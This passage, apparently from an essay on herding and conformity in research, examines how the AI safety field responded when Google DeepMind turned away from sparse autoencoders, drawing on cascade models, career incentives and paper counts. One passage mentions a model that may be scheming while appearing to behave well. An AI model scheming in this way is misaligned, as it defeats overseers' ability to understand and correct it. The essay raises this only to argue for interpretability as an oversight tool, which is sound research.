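and stay. This follower is more likely to be wrong than one who copies, but everyone later can learn from the choice. If the first ten people in a queue are this stubborn, the eleventh can work out ten signals. A field therefore benefits from having some overconfident researchers, although if everyone stayed this stubborn nobody would use anyone else's evidence.

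### When crowding stops people copying

As more people work on an agenda, one more person usually adds less, so each person's choice to join affects the payoff for others. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in an earlier version of their survey that such effects can either strengthen or weaken cascades.

Suppose the leader moves from an old agenda to a new one, and exactly one of the two is good. A follower whose own evidence favours the old agenda still thinks the new one is more likely to be good, by 12 to 7. Moving is worthwhile only if

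12 × value of joining the new agenda > 7 × value of staying with the old one

where each value assumes that the agenda is good. The follower should therefore stay once crowding reduces the value of joining the new agenda to less than 7/12, or 58%, of the value of staying.

If each person already on the new agenda reduces what the next one adds by 10%, and the old agenda isn't crowded, the first five followers switch regardless of their own evidence. The sixth would add only 53% (0.9⁶) of the full value, so they stay if their own evidence favours the old agenda. They still think the leader is probably right, but they have a better chance of being useful on the old agenda. Because the sixth follower's choice depends on their own evidence, anyone watching can learn from it.

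Shared software, larger conferences and easier hiring make a popular agenda more attractive, so a follower may join despite strong evidence against it.

### Cascades among people

Laboratory experiments show that people do form cascades. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) reports an experiment in which participants guessed which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each participant in turn saw a private draw from the urn and announced a guess, earning money if it was correct. When early guesses agreed strongly enough to make copying rational, later participants usually copied them, whatever their own draw suggested.

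Bikhchandani and colleagues mention field experiments at the Chicago Board of Trade in which financial professionals also followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals.

People can fail to notice when others have been copying. *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (Richardson, Davis and Keil) describes earlier studies in which several people each drew a ball from an urn and guessed the urn's main colour. In one version, each person heard the earlier guesses; in the other, nobody did. Participants trusted unanimous guesses equally in both versions. When asked to compare the two directly, about 35–40% favoured each version and 25% had no preference.

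Richardson and colleagues suspected that people would be more skeptical if the speakers had an obvious social reason to agree. They described a team of five choosing between a yellow and a blue model aeroplane. Four members privately preferred blue, and one, Max, preferred yellow. The members voted aloud, starting with Max. The researchers told 118 participants that Max was very popular and told another 120 nothing about his status.

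Of the 118 participants who were told that Max was popular, 88 expected at least one later speaker to switch publicly to yellow, and 52 expected all four to switch. Of the 120 who were not told this, 46 expected at least one to switch and 19 expected all four to. About three-quarters of each group expected all four later speakers to still prefer blue privately. Participants also preferred blue themselves, even if they expected the team to choose yellow.

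In real life, people rarely know what others privately believe, so a second experiment showed participants only five public votes for yellow. Their ratings of the aeroplanes, from 1 (definitely blue) to 20 (definitely yellow), averaged 14.2 when they knew nothing about the first speaker's status and 12.9 when he was popular. They discounted the popular speaker's followers somewhat, but still thought yellow was better.

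Speaking order mattered a lot. In a third experiment, the person who preferred yellow spoke last. About 90% of participants expected the team to choose blue, and his popularity made little difference to whether they trusted the team's decision.

These participants noticed that people might vote against their beliefs to please someone popular. In a rational cascade, followers sincerely believe that the leader is probably right, so an observer looking for insincere agreement would find none. Unlike Max's, a leading laboratory's prestige comes partly from knowing more than others. Observers therefore have a good reason to trust its followers as well as a reason to discount them.

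### Copying among AI systems

Researchers increasingly use AI systems to search and assess the literature, and these systems can copy one another too. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 1,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to choose papers to read. Each instance saw the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles the *American Economic Review* published in 2025 and could choose any number of them.

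He divided the instances into ten communities of 100. Within each community, the instances chose one at a time. In five communities, each instance could see how many earlier ones had chosen each paper. In the other five, instances saw only the papers.

| Outcome | Without counts | With counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of papers chosen | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers chosen at least once across five communities | 90 | 73 |
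| Papers accounting for 80% of choices in an average community | 22.6 | 13.2 |

The overall rankings of papers were almost the same in both conditions, so the counts mainly concentrated attention on papers the model already tended to favor. But early luck also mattered. If a paper was ten percentage points more popular than expected among the first ten instances in a community, it was about three points more popular among the rest when they could see the counts, but only 0.2 points when they couldn't.

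Chupilkin then tested this by giving randomly chosen papers a false head start. He picked 20 papers of middling appeal and set up 20 new communities of ten instances each. In each community, ten of the papers began with five invented selections and the other ten began with none. The instances chose the papers with invented selections 60% of the time, and the same papers without them 14% of the time.

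This is a very large effect, but it isn't a cascade in the economists' sense. The instances had no private signals, since they had all read the same abstracts, and a count of five gave them little extra information about a paper's quality. They may have taken the counts as a hint about what they ought to choose. The experiment used only one model, at a low reasoning setting. It shows that visible popularity can redirect such a system's attention, but not whether the resulting choices were worse, because it had no measure of which papers were worth reading.

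Someone using several AI instances to survey a research agenda can guard against a cascade by hiding citation counts and other instances' selections from each instance until it has made its own choices.

### When less communication improves a group's conclusion

Scientists usually share data as well as conclusions, and they can keep running experiments. Philosophers of science have used simulations to study whether more communication helps under these conditions. The simulated scientists choose between two methods, starting with random opinions. In each round, they test the method they currently favour and share the results with their neighbours in a network.

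Kevin Zollman found that a group in which everyone shares results with everyone else can do worse than a more sparsely connected one. When early tests of the better method go badly by chance, the whole group finds out at once. If everyone then gives up on the method, nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. In a sparser network, some scientists don't hear about the bad results immediately and keep testing the method.

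Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, found only a small effect of this kind in their own simulations. The differences between networks became much larger when they added scientists who wanted to do what their neighbours did. Such a scientist values method A at

k(a − b) + expected success rate of A

where a and b are the numbers of neighbours who used methods A and B in the last round, and k measures the desire to conform. She values B in the same way, with a and b swapped.

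In the main simulations, method A worked 50% of the time and method B 55%. In a group of ten where everyone is connected and k is 0.1, if a scientist's nine colleagues split five to four in favour of A, conformity adds 0.1 to her value for A and subtracts 0.1 from her value for B. This gap of 0.2 is four times the real difference between the methods, so she would choose A even if she knew that B was better.

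When members had almost no desire to conform, everyone in a randomly connected group ended up using the better method 96% of the time. With k at 0.1, this fell to 55%. Conformity did more damage when there were more methods to choose from. With k at 0.5 and five methods, groups chose the best one 19% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing, compared with more than 88% without conformity.

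Less communication helped these scientists because it also reduced the pressure on them. When k was 0.1 and the scientists formed a ring, each connected to two others, they chose the better method 87% of the time. A scientist with one neighbour using each method feels no net pressure and can follow the evidence. When Weatherall and O'Connor added a central scientist connected to everyone in the ring, the figure fell to 57%. The central scientist influenced the whole group but was also under pressure from all of it. A leading laboratory may have the same influence with much less pressure to conform, a case the model doesn't include.

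Conformity can help if the scientists can't share data. In another of Zollman's models, each scientist gets one piece of evidence at the start and then only states an opinion. Scientists who adopt the majority opinion among their neighbours often become more accurate, because that opinion combines evidence that people gathered separately. The vote among 21 followers works for the same reason. In both cases people form an opinion before hearing anyone else's, so a field can benefit from communication by delaying it until everyone has made a first judgement.

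These simulations are sensitive to their assumptions. Weatherall and O'Connor are confident that conformity is generally harmful, but treat many of their more specific results as possibilities. They also let the simulated scientists occasionally ignore their neighbours and test the method they privately thought best. When the scientists did this often enough, groups were more likely to reach accurate beliefs and less likely to stay stuck with the worse method.

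## Following for reputation, funding and careers

Weatherall and O'Connor gave their simulated scientists a desire to conform without asking where it came from. In a real field, some of it probably comes from career concerns. Employers and funders can't observe a researcher's judgement directly, so they infer it partly from what the researcher chooses to work on. Researchers who know this have a reason to make whichever choice looks best to them. *Reputational herding* happens when people follow others because being wrong alone would hurt their reputation more than being wrong with others.

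In the standard model, from Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), business managers who worry about their reputations may copy one another's investments and ignore substantial evidence of their own. This is rational for the managers even though it is wasteful for society.

### Why disagreeing with a leader looks bad

In the model, one manager decides whether to invest, and a second manager sees the decision before making their own. The same reasoning applies to a researcher who has just seen a leader drop a research agenda.

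Suppose the agenda is equally likely to be good or poor, and half of all researchers are able. An able researcher's private evidence about the agenda is right 80% of the time, and anyone else's is right 50% of the time. No researcher knows whether they are able. Eventually everyone finds out whether the agenda was good, and employers then judge how likely each researcher is to be able. The researchers care only about that judgement.

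The model's key assumption is that able people each see "a piece of the same truth" (Moreno de Barreda, *Reputational Herding*, 2011). In the simplest version, any two able researchers have identical evidence, so if two researchers disagree, at least one of them isn't able.

The leader has unfavourable evidence and leaves the agenda. The follower has favourable evidence, which exactly balances the leader's, so the follower thinks the agenda is 50% likely to be good. The table shows employers' estimates of the probability that the follower is able, if they assume that both researchers acted on their own evidence.

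| Follower's choice | Agenda turns out good | Agenda turns out poor | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays | 53% | 13% | 33% |
| Leaves | 46% | 65% | 56% |

If the follower leaves too and the agenda turns out to be good, both researchers were wrong. But two able people could have had the same bad luck, so employers' estimate of the chance that the follower is able falls only from 50% to 46%. If the follower stays and the agenda turns out to be poor, their estimate falls to 13%. The follower therefore leaves, despite having no reason to think the leader is more likely to be right.

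Employers who understand this learn nothing from the follower's departure and keep their estimate at 50%. The follower still leaves, because 50% is better than the 33% the follower can expect from staying.

Reputational herding can be harder to break than an information cascade. A follower with evenly balanced evidence who cared only about choosing well would stay after any favourable public result, however weak. The follower in the table would stay only if at least 88% sure that the agenda was good, which would require a public result with a likelihood ratio of more than 7.

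Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able people to have similar evidence. If their evidence is independent, the follower in this example expects a reputation of 45% from either choice and has no reason to copy. But Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that whether the two choices are equal depends on the starting odds. If the agenda began with a 40% chance of being good, the follower would expect 48% from leaving and 42% from staying. With enough people choosing in turn, reputational herding eventually begins whatever the starting odds, and similar evidence makes it stronger.

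Reputational herding is a particular problem for research that will probably fail but would be very valuable if it worked. Suppose success is worth 3 and failure costs 1. An agenda with a 40% chance of success is then worth pursuing, since

0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

but a researcher who wants to look able will bet on the likelier outcome, which is failure, and leave.

### From managers to researchers

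The model could apply to AI safety in several ways, though the evidence for each is uneven.

A laboratory might prefer candidates who dropped SAEs when DeepMind did, because they seem to share its judgement. Akash observed that many people entering the field hope to work at a laboratory, so they have a motive to make this impression. It is conjecture that laboratories mark down candidates who stay with an abandoned agenda. An interviewer might instead be impressed by someone who stayed for good reasons.

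Employers usually hire before anyone knows whether an agenda was good. If employers judge the follower in the example only by whether the follower agreed with the leader, they will put the probability that the follower is able at 60% after agreement and 33% after disagreement. Even a follower who is certain that the agenda is good then does better by leaving it, because the proof will come too late to help.

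Mentors can pass a leading lab's research choices on to students. Lab researchers do mentor outsiders, as Nanda did when he supervised the SAE probing paper. It is less clear that students copy their mentors for the sake of reputation, since they may just want a topic their mentor can help with.

Peer reviewers may expect researchers to justify working on a method that a leading laboratory has dropped, but not working on the laboratory's new topic. This is plausible, but it is conjecture.

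Grantmakers resemble the managers in the model more closely, since they invest other people's money. If a grant for SAE research fails, a donor may ask why the grantmaker ignored DeepMind's warning. If a grant for DeepMind's new direction fails, the grantmaker can say that the experts were wrong too. AI safety funding is concentrated, as is well documented, so much of the field could be affected if even a few grantmakers fear the donor's question. But there is no direct evidence that grantmakers think this way.

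### What happens when a leading scientist dies

When DeepMind turned away from SAEs, it gave outsiders both evidence about the method and an example to follow, so their later choices could be a response to either. A leading scientist's death, by contrast, provides no evidence about the merits of the scientist's research agenda. If the field changes afterwards, the cause must be some other influence the scientist's presence had on it.

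*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Half were 61 or younger, and about 41% died suddenly.

For each recent paper from a star's laboratory, the researchers used an algorithm to find other papers with similar content, and treated each set as a small subfield. They compared 3,076 subfields of stars who had died with 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive. They matched the stars by age, and the original papers by journal, year, number of authors and citations. They left out the stars' own papers so that losing them couldn't explain any decline.

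| Papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death |
| --- | --- |
| By people who had written papers with the star | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, between the 95th and 99th percentiles for citations | +26% |
| By everyone else, in the top 1% for citations | +38% |

People who had never worked with the star had written about 89% of the papers, so within five years the increase in their output made up for the decline among collaborators. Most of their extra papers were influential, and the number of papers in the least-cited quarter didn't clearly change.

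Most of this growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They studied its central questions but drew on newer ideas from other areas.

Very few of the stars could have kept outsiders out directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on grant panels at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to put outsiders off. Outsiders' output rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars, but by only about 4% after those of the others.

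Some stars' collaborators may have continued to protect the field. Among the more highly cited stars, outsiders' output rose by about 14% when few of the star's collaborators had served on NIH panels, but did not rise when more had. This is some evidence that careers and grants can preserve a leader's influence. However, it is only a correlation, and the estimate of no increase is very uncertain.

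When a research leader dies, the field loses more than their reputation, because collaborators also lose a source of ideas and practical help, and newcomers lose a formidable competitor. The changes that follow therefore reflect all of the leader's influence apart from any evidence about the agenda, and deference is only one part of that influence.

The results also suggest that leaders can deter people as well as attract them. The stars' collaborators worked on the stars' topics, but outsiders tended to stay away until the star died. A lab that leaves a topic may likewise make room for others, since a university group that didn't want to compete with DeepMind on SAEs no longer has to. But unlike a death, DeepMind's departure came with a warning that the method was disappointing, which would discourage the same group.

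It's also unclear whether the newcomers made science as a whole more productive. Their total output didn't rise, so they were probably neglecting other subfields. Azoulay and colleagues also caution that insiders are more likely to take over in fields that need expensive, specialised equipment. Research on the largest AI models is such a field, while work on small open models like Gemma 2 9B is closer to the life sciences they studied.

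### The pivot penalty

Following a leader into a new area can reduce the impact of a researcher's work, even when the leader is right. In *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, Hill and colleagues (2025) found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. They called this the *pivot penalty*.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an evaluator for The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of research, praised the data but thought that Hill and colleagues had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The evaluator suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty. For example, a researcher's first paper in a new area might have little impact but make later successes possible. The evaluator also questioned the use of journals instead of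 fields in the analysis.

If a pivot would reduce the impact of a researcher's work by 30%, the new agenda would have to be at least 1.43 times (1/0.7) as valuable as the old one to make the move worthwhile. A researcher who is convinced that the leader's new agenda is 20% better should still stay with the old one.

Changing research direction is harder the more the new work differs from the old. Someone who moves from SAEs to linear probes can keep using the same models and much of the same software, while someone who moves from SAEs to AI policy has to learn almost everything again. The leading lab may also have chosen a direction that suits its own staff, so the same change could be much harder for a follower.

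This penalty should slow herding among established researchers. New doctoral students have little earlier work to abandon, so they lose less by following a leader. If so, a leading lab's change of direction would affect newcomers' choice of topic before it affects experienced researchers' work. This is an inference from the penalty, and Hill and colleagues are not known to have tested it.

### Safe topics and popular topics

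If scientific careers reward caution, scientists should mostly choose familiar topics. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans looked for this pattern in about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts. They treated two chemicals that appeared in the same paper as linked. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of links repeated ones already published, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a new chemical.

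These proportions hardly changed, even though opportunities for new work grew. Unexplored links outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008.

Riskier papers received more citations. The average was 8.4 for papers that only repeated known links, 11.0 for those with a new link, and 12.9 for those with a new chemical. But a project that fails may never become a paper, so its expected citations are

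probability of publication × average citations if published

If 90% of repeat projects lead to a paper, projects on new links have to succeed at least 69% of the time to do as well, and those on new chemicals at least 58%. Foster and colleagues thought the true success rates were probably lower, but they couldn't check because their data didn't include failed projects.

Prize-winning scientists took more risks than others, so Foster and colleagues suggested that scientists sometimes take risks in the hope of becoming famous. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), Evans proposed funding scientists independently of their projects, so that they could balance risky and safer work.

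Repeating known links is cautious, but researchers can do it without following a leader, and some of it is useful replication. A leader could make matters worse by changing which topics seem safe. In AI safety, a student might reasonably think that the safest career choice is to study whatever the large laboratories are currently studying.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Do Mathematicians, Economists and Biomedical Scientists Trace Large Topics More Strongly Than Physicists?*, measured the pull of popular topics more directly. They found that the number of new papers on a topic was roughly proportional to

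(number of existing papers)^α

where α was 0.73 in physics, 0.92 in mathematics, 0.64 in economics and 0.45 in biomedicine, outside the top journals. A physics topic with ten times as many existing papers therefore attracted about 5.4 times as many new ones. In top physics journals, α was 0.59, and the figure was about 3.9.

Since α was below 1 in every field, large topics attracted fewer new papers relative to their size than small ones did. This preference for large topics is much weaker than a runaway fashion would produce. Li and colleagues also couldn't tell whether scientists preferred large topics because they were popular or because the most valuable topics had grown large.

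AI tools may also be narrowing science by drawing work towards the areas with the most data. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) proposes this explanation for patterns in 41.3 million natural science papers. The study links the adoption of AI tools to professional advantages for individual scientists, but also to a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics that scientists study and a 22% reduction in their engagement with one another.

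Scientists could all move to an area because it has data and tools available, without copying anyone. A leading laboratory might therefore influence a field more by releasing them than by announcing its opinion of a research agenda.

Copying should also make communities differ from one another, because each builds on its own early chance choices. If data alone attracts people, separate communities should end up with similar topics. In Chupilkin's experiment with AI instances choosing papers, two communities that could see earlier choices differed in how they distributed 10.6% of their selections on average, compared with 7.3% for two that couldn't.

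### When convergence helps

Some convergence would be useful even if the leader had picked an agenda at random. Suppose a shared tool costs $500,000 to build and saves each group that uses it $50,000. It pays for itself once ten groups use it. If the same ten groups worked on ten unrelated methods, nobody could justify building it. DeepMind's SAE collections are shared tools like this.

Convergence also makes results easier to compare. If one group tests SAEs on one model and dataset, and another tests probes on different ones, a difference in performance could come from the model, the data or the method. AxBench could compare SAEs with simpler ways of steering a model because it tested them all on the same tasks.

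A method also needs enough people who understand it. They can review one another's papers, replicate surprising results and train students. A researcher who stays on an agenda after everyone else has left may have nobody to point out an obvious mistake.

Azoulay and colleagues suggest that even gatekeeping may help a young field by letting researchers build on shared assumptions and methods. The chance to lead a field might also encourage scientists to take risks. They couldn't test either idea with their data, but both could apply to interpretability, which is young and still lacks agreed measures of success.

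Shared assumptions can also be wrong. DeepMind's team, for example, used the same measure of SAE quality as much of the field and later came to think it was wrong. Researchers can avoid some of this risk by sharing models, datasets and benchmarks while using different methods, so that their results can be compared without everyone joining the leader's agenda.

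## How the field responded to the turn away from sparse autoencoders

After DeepMind's March 2025 post, SAEs fell out of favor with many of the researchers who had been excited about them. Some had read the experiments and found them convincing, while others may have been herding, moving away because DeepMind did. There are signs of both. Most of the researchers who explained their reasons publicly had engaged with the evidence, and a few had given up on SAEs earlier or for other reasons. But a cruder claim, that SAEs simply don't work, also spread in conversation. Published papers show little sign that researchers abandoned SAEs.

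### How to tell learning from copying

People who learn from evidence and people who copy a leader may both leave a research direction, but they should differ in when they leave, what they cite, what they give up and how they handle disagreement.

| | If researchers learned | If researchers copied DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When they left | Some left before March 2025, as earlier results came in | Almost all left afterwards |
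| What they cite | Particular experiments, including their weaknesses | The decision |
| What they gave up | The uses that the experiments tested | SAEs in general |
| What informed dissenters did | Stayed and argued their case | Left too, or kept quiet |

Researchers who left sparse autoencoders before DeepMind's announcement can't have been copying it. A later departure is only weak evidence of copying, because DeepMind published its main experiment and its decision in the same post, so people who left because of the experiment also left after the announcement. Suppose 30% of those who judged for themselves left before the announcement, while the other 70% and all the copiers left after it. A copier would then be only about 1.4 times (1/0.7) as likely to leave late as someone who judged independently.

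Dissent is informative because in a complete cascade even people with good results of their own would have followed DeepMind.

### How SAEs became popular

Researchers may have herded into sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the first place. Two teams, one of them at Anthropic, introduced the method for language models in 2023. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso writes that the field was excited about it that year and especially in 2024. He attributes much of its later popularity to Neel Nanda's charisma and to the number of enthusiastic young people Nanda was mentoring. Anthropic also briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had turned up the SAE latent for it.

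Mechanistic interpretability as a whole was also growing quickly. Robert Wiblin, introducing his interview with Nanda, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years.

In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott complained that interpretability owed its standing to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and some grantmakers, in effect accusing the field of deference. But they also suggested that mathematically inclined researchers like the idea of a complete, nuts-and-bolts account of a system. These researchers might all have chosen the field independently because they share that taste.

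The history that Hendrycks and Hiscott tell fits either explanation. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model's decision, looked compelling until a 2020 paper found that they barely changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers. One neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished with a different dataset. Herding would produce repeated excitement and disappointment like this, but so would ordinary research on a hard problem, especially when critics pick the examples.

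Some people judged SAEs by how many others worked on them. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a self-described outsider asked an online forum how seriously to take bad news about the method. The outsider guessed that work on SAEs made up half of mechanistic interpretability and thought it unlikely "that so many talented people went astray".

That reasoning assumes each researcher judged independently. If Garriga-Alonso is right about why people joined, many of them relied on the same few leaders. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, even hundreds of researchers' opinions would be worth no more than 2.5 independent ones.

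### Departures that came earlier

Lee Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs for theoretical reasons, after coming to a different view of what concepts in a language model are. Garriga-Alonso doesn't say when this happened, but he lists it among the doubts that had built up by the time of DeepMind's post, which he calls the apparent inflection point.

The group turned to *weight decomposition*. Whereas an SAE splits up a model's activations, which change with every input, this method splits up the weights, the fixed numbers the model applies to every input. Each piece should therefore correspond to something the model does rather than something it represents.

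This departure is stronger evidence than another failed probing experiment would be. It rests on an argument about the nature of concepts, which could also be wrong, but not because of the flaw that Marks saw in sparse probes.

Another doubt came from tests on models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers often label SAE latents by *auto-interpretability*, in which an AI system reads the texts that activate a latent and writes an explanation. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs and auto-interpretability together seemed to work about as well on these random models as on trained ones. The "concepts" this method finds in a trained model might therefore not be what the model has learned.

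Garriga-Alonso thinks the result mainly shows a problem with auto-interpretability, and notes that SAEs did better in small networks where researchers knew which concepts the inputs contained. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies on language processing, also treats the result as a problem with auto-interpretability scores, which don't necessarily distinguish what a model has learned from structure that was there before training.

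By March 2025, at least one other researcher had already switched from mechanistic interpretability to evaluations and other work on models' internals, according to the exchange that Marks copied to the forum. This person thought SAEs were still underperforming relative to the field's investment in them, which is close to what DeepMind concluded.

These early departures show that some people had their own reasons for leaving, but nobody has surveyed the field, so the number is unknown.

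### What people cited

Garriga-Alonso reports that people now tell him SAEs don't work, implying that he should work on something else. He considers this an overcorrection. Their claim comes without an experiment to support it and is broader than anything Smith and colleagues claimed. Garriga-Alonso himself overstates the DeepMind team's decision. He writes that the team was stopping work on SAEs, but it had stopped trying to improve them and kept them as a tool. If someone so sympathetic to SAEs remembers the decision as more sweeping than it was, others probably do too.

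Citations can't show whether people relied on DeepMind's negative results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or on its decision to deprioritise SAE research, because a reader who cared about only one would cite the same post. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which asks whether SAEs beat random baselines, cites the post. The post's title mentions both the results and the decision.

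The discussion under the post is more revealing, because many commenters examined the experiments. One thought the harmful-intent test was unfair to SAEs for a different reason from Marks's. The test starts with a human concept and looks for it inside the model, but the model may use a slightly different concept. Suppose the model's version agrees with the human one on 98% of prompts. An SAE that captured the model's version perfectly could still lose to a linear probe fitted to the human labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it.

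That would be a better test of whether SAEs find the concepts a model uses. It wouldn't justify using them to detect harmful intent, because a company that wants to catch harmful requests needs a detector whose results match human judgments.

Another commenter questioned an experiment in which the DeepMind team had penalised latents for being active too often. Such latents are hard to interpret, but they might still represent something real in the model. If so, the penalty would make the latents easier to interpret but less accurate as a representation of the model. A member of the team replied that this was quite plausible, and that the team had shared the penalty as an interesting idea rather than a proven improvement.

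Three months later, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) addressed the same question and supported the commenter's view. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had signed the March post, was a co-author. The work may have begun before the exchange, so the comment did not necessarily prompt it. Either way, at least one member of the DeepMind team still had his name on new basic research about SAEs after the announcement.

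People who comment at length on a technical post are not typical of its readers. Someone who saw the headline and changed topic might never appear in the discussion. The discussion can therefore show that some researchers learned from the evidence, but not that few copied the lab's decision.

### Counting SAE papers

Nobody appears to have published a count of SAE papers by month or by conference. A monthly count might show whether work fell after March 2025. The nearest substitute is the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, which sorts its 138 studies by year. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) also reports the number of submissions to the three workshops held so far, but these cover the whole field rather than only SAEs.

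| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE studies in the survey | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66, to 12 October |
| Workshop submissions on all topics | No workshop | 143 | 320 | 801 |

Neither row looks like a decline in the field, but neither measures SAE research well. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that their figures are not a growth curve. They searched mainly for work from 2024 to 2026 and dated each study by the version they selected, so a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025 counts as 2025. Their survey lists the study by Heap and colleagues under 2026, while Garriga-Alonso dates it to 2025.

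Because of publication lag, even a perfect count of papers would show a decline in research late and gradually. Suppose researchers start ten SAE projects a month until the end of March 2025 and five a month from then on. Each project takes between 6 and 17 months to become a paper, with every length equally likely. The number of papers published each month doesn't start to fall until October 2025, so the total for 2025 is about 118, compared with 120 in 2024. Most of the decline appears in 2026, when the total is 75.

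If new projects had halved, the drop should be visible by October 2026, but the survey already has more studies from 2026 than from all of 2025. This is modest evidence against a collapse in SAE research. It can't rule out a decline in SAEs' share of interpretability research, because the field was growing so fast. Workshop submissions rose 2.5-fold between the last two editions, only seven months apart.

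Some of that growth came from AI-written papers. Arditi and colleagues, who chaired the workshop, used a program that detects AI-generated text and found much more of it in 2026 than before. Single-author papers, which tended to contain more of this text, rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. Excluding single-author papers, submissions still grew from about 130 to about 600.

Academic databases are worse still. For *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched one database for mechanistic interpretability and machine learning and found 23 publications from 2024. The workshop alone received six times as many submissions that year. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka explain that researchers publish much of this work on blogs and forums, and that others do similar work without calling it mechanistic interpretability.

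They also describe two communities, one that grew up on forums such as LessWrong and another among academic researchers in language processing, which at first knew little of each other's work. This split could explain how the bubble popped while the number of papers grew, though nobody has tested that explanation. DeepMind announced its decision on the forums, where safety researchers would have seen it at once. Academics outside that community may have been discovering SAEs just as the first community was losing enthusiasm for them, particularly since DeepMind and others had released trained SAEs for anyone to use.

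### What researchers gave up

DeepMind's evidence concerned concepts researchers had already chosen, such as harmful intent or knowledge of biology, and had little bearing on using SAEs to find concepts nobody had thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise wrote that they could not discount SAEs' usefulness on other tasks. Researchers following only this evidence would have stopped using SAEs to detect and steer known concepts but continued using them for discovery.

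Peng, Movva and colleagues argue explicitly for this division in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They say it separates the existing negative results from the positive ones, and they propose uses for SAEs in auditing AI systems and in the social and health sciences. This is a clear case of learning, because they take the negative results seriously and examine how far they extend.

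Many other researchers still used SAEs for the kinds of tasks where DeepMind had found them disappointing. The survey includes studies from 2026 that use SAEs to control a model's language, make it refuse harmful requests or remove knowledge from it. These researchers were neither copying DeepMind nor accepting its evidence as final. Some may have thought they could do better, and others may never have seen the post.

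DeepMind had also recommended less work on the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and using few latents. In the survey, studies mainly about designing better dictionaries fell from 23% of the total in 2025 to 15% in 2026. Part of this fall was due to a sharp increase in papers on speech and images. Without those papers, the share fell from 23% (12 of 52) to 18% (10 of 55), which could be due to chance.

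It is also unclear how many people took up DeepMind's new direction. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work in this way. But it includes an auditing project that Marks was already discussing in March 2025, and it lists Marks and Sharkey among the people involved. Many of these researchers were therefore doing pragmatic work before DeepMind invited anyone to join it, so the estimate does not show how many followed DeepMind.

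### Dissent over the larger ambition

The December 2025 post drew a different kind of disagreement because Google DeepMind was now questioning whether researchers should try to reverse-engineer models at all. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended that effort the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he described as his personal opinion rather than his team's position.

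Gao argues that fully understanding a model would be like having a debugger that shows a program's whole state. Without one, a programmer has to print out a few values at a time and guess, which gives little information each time and can build up a misleading picture. Full understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model may or may not be scheming. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's, and thinks a safety method that people understand is more likely to keep working on it, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

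The DeepMind team had complained that ambitious work lacked good ways to measure progress. Gao thinks good measures exist. Researchers can write an explanation of when each feature is active, replace the model's real activations with ones simulated from the explanations, and measure how much worse the model performs. If the explanations were complete, the model would perform just as well.

Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind. Gao takes this to mean there is plenty of room to improve. But a test that every method fails can't help researchers choose between two methods, so they must rely on weaker tests for now. Gao also admits that people have little incentive to use stricter tests, because a circuit that passes one may look no more impressive than earlier circuits.

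Gao's main example of progress is OpenAI's work on *weight-sparse* models. Researchers train these models with most of their weights set to zero, so each part connects to only a few others and the model's behaviour is easier to trace. In a well-known 2022 study of an ordinary model, the explanation of one simple behaviour used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out a large part of the network. Gao says his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check an explanation, the researchers replace everything outside it with average values and see whether the behaviour remains.

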